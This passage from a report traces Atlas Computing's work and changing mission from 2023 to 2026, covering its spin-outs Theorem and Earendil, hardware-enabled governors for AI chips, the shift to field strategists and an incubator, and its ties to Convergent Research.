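Atlas hired Gross for the ten months of the grant, but he left almost as soon as the project began, and Rademaker and Lin took up the work part-time. They sent Schmidt Sciences monthly updates. Miyazono did not mention a finished tool in his letters of August and November 2025, and it is unclear whether the team completed one.

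### Jason Gross and Theorem

For his PhD at MIT, Gross worked on verified cryptographic code that now helps protect web traffic, a project he estimates took fifteen person-years. In April 2025, Miyazono wrote that Atlas had "spun out" Gross to pursue ambitious projects in autoformalization, the use of AI to turn ordinary language into formal statements.

This appears to have become Theorem, a company that Gross founded in 2025 with Rajashree Agrawal, a machine learning engineer. Y Combinator's *Theorem* lists the company in the start-up accelerator's Spring 2025 batch. Theorem later raised $6 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures, according to VentureBeat, and had four employees at the time. The article does not mention Atlas, and nothing public indicates that Atlas owns a share of the company. "Spun out" may mean only that Gross left with Miyazono's support.

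Theorem sells verification of AI-written code. One customer had a 1,500-page specification and an old program that crashed, leaked memory and ran far too slowly. Theorem reduced the document to an executable specification of a few hundred lines. Its system then generated 16,000 lines of code and checked that the code met the specification. By Theorem's account, the customer deployed the code without reading it, and the speed rose from 10 megabits to 1 gigabit per second.

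This is close to the workflow that Atlas had promoted, and a paying customer used it. It also supports the idea that a specification can stay short while the code grows. But somebody had to make sure that a few hundred lines captured everything important in 1,500 pages, which is the step the Specification IDE was meant to help with. VentureBeat does not explain how Theorem did that.

### Hardware-enabled governors and Earendil

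In mid-2024, Atlas began working on hardware, which was outside its two original areas. Miyazono wrote that nobody can post an inspector beside every atom of uranium, but it might be possible to do something similar for AI chips. Sencan joined for three months to build a prototype of a hardware-enabled governor, a secure component in or around a chip that enforces or reports on rules for the chip's use.

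Suppose two countries agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size without telling the other. A governor on each chip could count the calculations and sign a report that the total was below the limit. The other country could check the signature without seeing the model or its data. The agreement would fail if a chip's owner could open the governor and change the count, so the governor needs strong physical protection.

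Miyazono does not say in his letters whether Sencan's prototype worked, but the project attracted money quickly. In late 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran a funding round for this kind of hardware. According to its *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), the fund recommended giving a company called Earendil $778,000 for security layers and $564,000 for standards infrastructure. The two grants made up about a third of the $4.1 million round, more than any other applicant received.

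Atlas's hardware work moved to Earendil. In March 2025 Miyazono wrote that Earendil would develop technical designs and methods for manufacturing the security layers, and that he would be a senior adviser. He did not name its head, though Sencan fits his earlier description of a contractor who would leave once he had funding. The work had begun as a three-month experiment. Within a year it was a separate company, with more money recommended for it than Atlas had raised by the time of its own announcement.

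### The goals for 2024

In his February 2024 letter, Miyazono set four main goals for the year. One was to secure funding for the toxicity competition and recruit someone to lead it. Atlas missed that goal, and Miyazono never reported doing either.

Atlas also wanted to convince NIST, the US agency that develops technical standards, to include provable safety properties in its approaches to AI. Windham was due to take part in a NIST event near Washington in July 2024. Miyazono's letters contain no sign that NIST changed its position.

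Miyazono also wanted to persuade at least one government official to help train more researchers in AI and formal verification. This looked promising in February, when he had found supporters at DARPA, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and the main obstacle seemed to be a shortage of trained people. In April, he and two groups that popularize mathematics were discussing teaching the subject. In his letters over the next year, he named no official who acted on the idea, so the outcome is unclear.

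The last goal was a conference for 200 people on AI designs with provable safety properties. Atlas held no event of that size in 2024, though it helped organize a small workshop in Berkeley that December on using AI to produce more proofs. In March 2025 it ran the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Guaranteed Safe AI is the wider family of designs that combine a model of the world, a specification and a verifier to give quantified safety guarantees.

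About 40 people from research, industry and philanthropy attended the summit. Miyazono reported "a few small wins" and hoped a large collaboration would follow, but he did not describe the wins or name the partners. Atlas postponed a workshop planned for Ottawa that May so it could organize a larger event, a conference on formal methods and AI called FMxAI, which took place later in 2025. Miyazono did not give the conference's attendance in his November letter, so it is unclear whether Atlas eventually reached 200 attendees.

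## How the stated mission changed from 2023 to 2026

Atlas changed the main description of its work in stages and had dropped formal methods from it by the first FMxAI conference in autumn 2025. Most of the descriptions below come from Miyazono or Atlas, but a forum editor wrote the first. The fourth comes from talk titles on a speaker's page at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that hosts technology workshops.

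| Date | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | "intended to house the Open Agency Architecture" | Lakin |
| February 2024 | Popularizing "provable safety properties" | Miyazono |
| April 2024 | Advancing AI capabilities that are "asymmetrically risk-reducing" | Atlas Computing |
| Around late 2024 | "Scalable Oversight" through specifications | Miyazono's talks |
| August 2025 | "making it easy for specialists to tackle the most important, neglected problems" | Atlas Computing |
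| February 2026 | Building organizations for "an AI Resilient future" | Miyazono |

In 2023, work had to serve davidad's design. A proof checker for it would count, but a better way to train chatbots would not.

"Provable safety properties" was a looser phrase. A safety property is a statement about how a system behaves, such as "no transfer leaves an account below zero". The phrase covered any design that allowed such statements to be proved, but not methods that relied on testing or on training a model to behave well.

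A capability is "asymmetrically risk-reducing" if it helps people prevent harm more than it helps them cause it. Verification tools fit this definition. Taken literally, it also covers AI that spots disease outbreaks early, because it does not require proofs. It does not cover a treaty on AI chips, which isn't an AI capability. Atlas meant something narrower in practice, since it still described its work as supporting davidad's programme.

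Scalable oversight means keeping people able to supervise AI output that is too plentiful or difficult for them to check directly. Miyazono's version relied on specifications and left out other approaches, such as having one AI model criticize another's answers. When Open Philanthropy recommended its $100,000 grant to Atlas, it similarly described the organization as studying "formal specifications for steering future AI models".

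Atlas's work was already broader than these descriptions. Its hardware-enabled governors, which Miyazono listed under "New Directions" in July 2024, had little to do with reviewing AI output. In April 2025, he wrote that Atlas was preparing proposals that "either we at Atlas or other experts could pursue". In August 2025, Atlas made finding work for other experts to do its whole strategy.

The August 2025 description names no technique. It requires a problem to be important and neglected, and Atlas said the solution could come from a start-up, an AI company, a nonprofit, a think tank or a policymaker. A plan to screen orders for synthetic DNA without using a formal specification would fit this description, though it would have been out of place in 2024. A verification project that several other groups were already pursuing would no longer fit, because the problem would not be neglected.

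The February 2026 version was more specific about what Atlas would produce, namely new organizations. EQL Tech's *AI Resilience Partner* (2026), a recruiter's job advert, defines AI resilience as society's ability to benefit from AI while withstanding its risks.

Miyazono explained the mission's limits in The Blockchain Socialist's *The Intelligence Curse w/ Evan Miyazono*, a podcast interview from spring 2026. He is interested only in catastrophic harms, and he includes existing problems only if AI would make them much worse. That still covers a lot, including attacks on the power grid, loss of trust in information and mass unemployment. For example, he wants people to start drafting a basic income bill now, because Congress might otherwise write a poor one in the month after a sudden rise in unemployment.

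### The turn in August 2025

In the letter announcing the new strategy, Atlas Computing also reported that Miyazono had become a research fellow at Convergent Research, a nonprofit that starts focused research organizations (FROs). His formal verification and hardware projects would continue, but he would do much of that work for Convergent. He argued that the projects made more sense at the scale of an FRO, which he puts at $10 million to $50 million over three to five years. This is plausible, since Atlas had raised only about $2 million in total by April 2026.

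Miyazono acknowledged that these projects had made up much of his work at Atlas. Gross had already left, and the hardware work had moved to Earendil. Atlas still had Miyazono's experience matching problems with people and first funders, and built its new strategy around that.

Tzu Kit Chan joined as chief of staff. Miyazono credited him with helping to form Atlas's strategy and clarify what it could do better than others. Chan also took over urgent but less important tasks, and by November he was representing Atlas at effective altruism conferences.

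That month Miyazono shared a public list of opportunities for new organizations. By February 2026 Atlas had a broad list of challenges, including biosecurity and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). A second list had about 20 challenges in cybersecurity alone.

Atlas's hiring changed along with its mission. It had previously advertised for a research lead in formal verification and AI, in *Formal Verification and AI Research Lead*. Now it wanted "field strategists" to plan new organizations, at $140,000 to $200,000 a year. *Field Strategist*, an early version of the advert, asked for people who could quickly understand machine learning, export control law and the ideological differences among people in AI, but it didn't ask for experience in formal methods.

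### The formal methods work that stayed

Rademaker, who had joined Atlas part-time for the Specification IDE, became one of two technical leads of CSLib, an open-source computer science library written in Lean. The project's white paper, *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), lists him under both Atlas and the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Brazil. His co-authors come from Amazon, Google DeepMind, several universities and the FRO that develops Lean.

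One half of CSLib is meant to contain proofs of the standard results of computer science. For merge sort, a common sorting method, it would include proofs that the output is correct and that sorting *n* items takes at most *n* × ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ comparisons, which is 24 for eight items.

The other half is for everyday code. As with Aeneas, software would translate programs from languages such as Rust, but it would first turn them into Boole, a simpler language that people can read easily. It would then generate the mathematical statements that must be true for a program to meet its specification, and people or AI systems would prove them in Lean. In February 2026 much of this was still a plan, though a prototype could already generate the statements for a simple program.

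CSLib is mainly meant to reduce the effort of verification. Barrett and colleagues note that seL4, the verified operating system core used in DARPA's aircraft project, took more than 20 person-years of proof work. With CSLib, developers could build systems from already verified parts.

Rademaker also started a project to move the proofs for s2n-bignum from an older proof system to Lean, as Reservoir's *Bignum-Lean* describes. s2n-bignum is Amazon's library for the very large numbers used in cryptography. Its code already had machine-checked proofs, so the project mainly makes them available in Lean. Amazon's first payment to Atlas on Open Collective came in February 2026, the month Miyazono announced the project. The ledger doesn't list a purpose, but the timing suggests the money was for this work.

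CSLib is a substantial project, but Atlas doesn't control it. A six-member steering group handles strategy and funding, according to CSLib (2026). CSLib's slides from May 2026 still list Rademaker as a technical lead.

Atlas organized FMxAI itself. Miyazono reported that 70% of survey respondents at the 2025 conference would attend again and highly recommend it to colleagues. He did not say how many people responded, so this is weak evidence of success. Atlas also set up a fund on Open Collective to reimburse expenses for a second event in June 2026, but it is unclear how it went.

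The work on specifications mostly moved to Convergent. In the spring 2026 interview, Miyazono said he was raising money for an FRO that would help people check whether a formal statement means what they intended. Its tools might generate a slightly different version and show when the difference would matter. For the bank's rule about balances, a tool could suggest a version that also requires the sender's consent, then show a transfer that only the original allows, such as Ben stealing from Ana. The staff would see the problem before anyone wrote the code. Miyazono would also like to use such tools for contracts, building codes and tax rules.

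Atlas therefore kept a conference and a role in a library run by others. Its most distinctive work, on the harder problem of getting specifications right, moved outside the organization.

### Did the aim change, or only the means?

In 2026, Miyazono emphasised the continuity in Atlas's mission. He said that davidad went to ARIA while he himself started a nonprofit to do the useful things that a government could not do well. He chose the name "Atlas" because he wanted a word for a set of maps, and planned to "chart courses to better futures". But he said this after the strategy had changed, when it would be natural to stress what had stayed the same.

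In its two-page summary from early 2024, Atlas Computing already said it was "supporting research, tech transfer, and startup formation", and it planned to coach researchers to become founders. Miyazono also remained interested in favouring defenders. In February 2024 he wanted to direct research towards "asymmetrically defensive capabilities", and two years later he was looking for ways to make the world "asymmetrically defensive".

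The founders in the 2024 plan were supposed to spread formal verification, and Atlas defined success as a much larger field and very broad use of its tools. In 2026, by contrast, a field strategist could succeed fully in the role even if no one wrote a proof.

In August 2025, Atlas's aim changed from getting the world to adopt a particular technique, formal verification, to getting someone to take responsibility for each neglected problem. By April 2026, *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks*, the text of Atlas Computing's home page, gave formal verification as an example of a possible solution. If the aim is defined more broadly as making an AI catastrophe less likely, only the means changed, but almost every AI safety organization shares that aim.

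### How the new method works

Miyazono wrote in February 2026 that many grantmakers complain of a shortage of organizations that can solve the most important problems. Atlas planned to start with a problem, design a solution and then find someone to lead it.

One of Miyazono's ideas shows how this might work. A company wants an AI system to attack its server to find weak points, but the system cannot tell whether the server belongs to the company or to a victim. He suggested the signature check in step 3, and the other details are invented.

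1. A field strategist asks experts which problems will matter as AI improves and which of them nobody is working on. They point to the missing proof of ownership.
2. The strategist finds the people with a stake in the problem, such as AI developers, hosting companies and security firms.
3. Together they design a solution. The server publishes a public key, and its owner signs each request with a matching private key that nobody else has. The AI system attacks only if the signature matches.
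4. The strategist finds likely funders and learns how they would decide.
5. With a recruiter, the strategist looks for a leader, perhaps someone who has spent ten years running the systems that websites use to prove their identity.
6. The leader takes over the plan and the contacts, and Atlas moves on to another problem.

Atlas made the third step stricter over time. In the early advert, strategists only had to identify a new organization's users and speak with them. A later version, *Field Strategist*, also required experts to attest that the solution was plausible and decision-makers to attest that the plan was sufficient. Atlas expected a new strategist to complete at least two such plans in six months and introduce one potential founder to funders. An experienced strategist might develop three to five organizations at once.

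Some solutions do not need a new organization. Miyazono mentioned Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who had used AI to find possible flaws in the Linux operating system but had not had time to check them all. Miyazono suggested that funders pay established security firms to check them.

### Comparison with other models

| Model | Who chooses the problem | Who leads the work | Usual result |
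|---|---|---|---|
| Incubator | The founder | The founder | A company ready for investors |
| Think tank | Its researchers | Often nobody after publication | A report or policy proposal |
| Network Goods | The studio | The studio's team, at first | A separate organization |
| Atlas in early 2026 | Atlas, with experts | A specialist from outside | A separate team |

The closest match is Network Goods, Miyazono's earlier venture studio. But the studio had a much larger team and budget and could pay for early work itself, while Atlas needs an outside funder for each project.

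Miyazono says that about seven founders across the studio and Atlas got their problem, a possible solution and their first funder through him. Since the studio produced five projects, perhaps two of those founders came from Atlas, most likely Gross and Sencan. Both had already worked on their technical problems at Atlas, so their companies aren't evidence that a strategist can write a plan and successfully hand it to a newcomer.

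Atlas wrote on its home page, "We're not an incubator, venture studio, or fellowship". By July 2026 it was advertising *Incubated Founder*, a programme it called an incubator. Founders would earn $150,000 to $250,000 a year and spend six months to two years developing a plan, aiming to launch with a grant of around $10 million. The first group would work on securing AI infrastructure, for example by preventing the theft of models or verifying that a data centre is not training new ones. The programme differed from a conventional incubator in that Atlas still didn't want applicants who already had the answer, but founders would now do much of the planning that Atlas had intended to do for them.

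The programme closely resembles the *Navigators Incubator* run by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Both have the same length, the same $10 million goal and nearly the same first topic, and some sentences in their descriptions are almost identical. Neither organization explains the connection. Atlas names Coefficient Giving as a funder that its founders could pitch to, so it may have chosen a topic it knew a funder wanted. That would make a grant more likely, but it would also mean that much of the choice was the funder's rather than Atlas's.

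There are good reasons to let a small team choose problems for others. A cryptographer who starts an organization needs the skills to find funders, advisers and users, and may never need them again, whereas a strategist can use them for every project. Experienced professionals may also be more willing to leave their jobs for a plan that experts and funders have already examined. And if a strategist finds that an idea won't work, Atlas has lost only a few months of salary.

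A small team cannot know cybersecurity, biosecurity and misinformation well enough to compare problems across them. It depends on experts, who lose little if a plan they called plausible later fails. New leaders may also be less committed to a plan they did not write, or less able to change it when something goes wrong. The founder programme should help, since founders develop their own plans. Atlas's method is most convincing for formal verification and hardware, where it has done technical work itself, and least convincing for subjects where it has no record.

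### Atlas in late 2026

Recruitment took longer than Miyazono had planned. In November 2025 he hoped to hire the first field strategists in December or January, and in February he hoped to hire them by the end of March. He was still looking at the time of the spring interview, when he said Atlas was somewhat limited by funding. Atlas wanted three to seven strategists, and three at the lowest advertised salary would cost $420,000 a year. Its Open Collective balance that April was about $167,000, though it may have held other money elsewhere.

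The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendation, which names Convergent as the recipient, would easily cover this. *Field Strategist* and *Incubated Founder* are adverts for jobs at Atlas, published under Convergent Research's name. In the newer strategist advert, Atlas called itself a "tiger team" for launching "interventions", a broader word than "organizations". It also replaced biosecurity with data centre security among its first priorities.

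Convergent was also building its own team for this work. In September 2026 it was looking for an AI resilience partner, at $200,000 to $350,000 a year, to identify gaps, recruit founders and raise money for new organizations. EQL Tech listed biosecurity, formal verification, trustworthy information and the governance of computing power among the possible areas. This work is very close to what Atlas set out to do in 2025. Atlas may now work largely as part of Convergent, or the two may share only money and recruitment, but neither has explained the arrangement publicly. It is also unclear whether Atlas has hired any field strategists or started its first group of founders.
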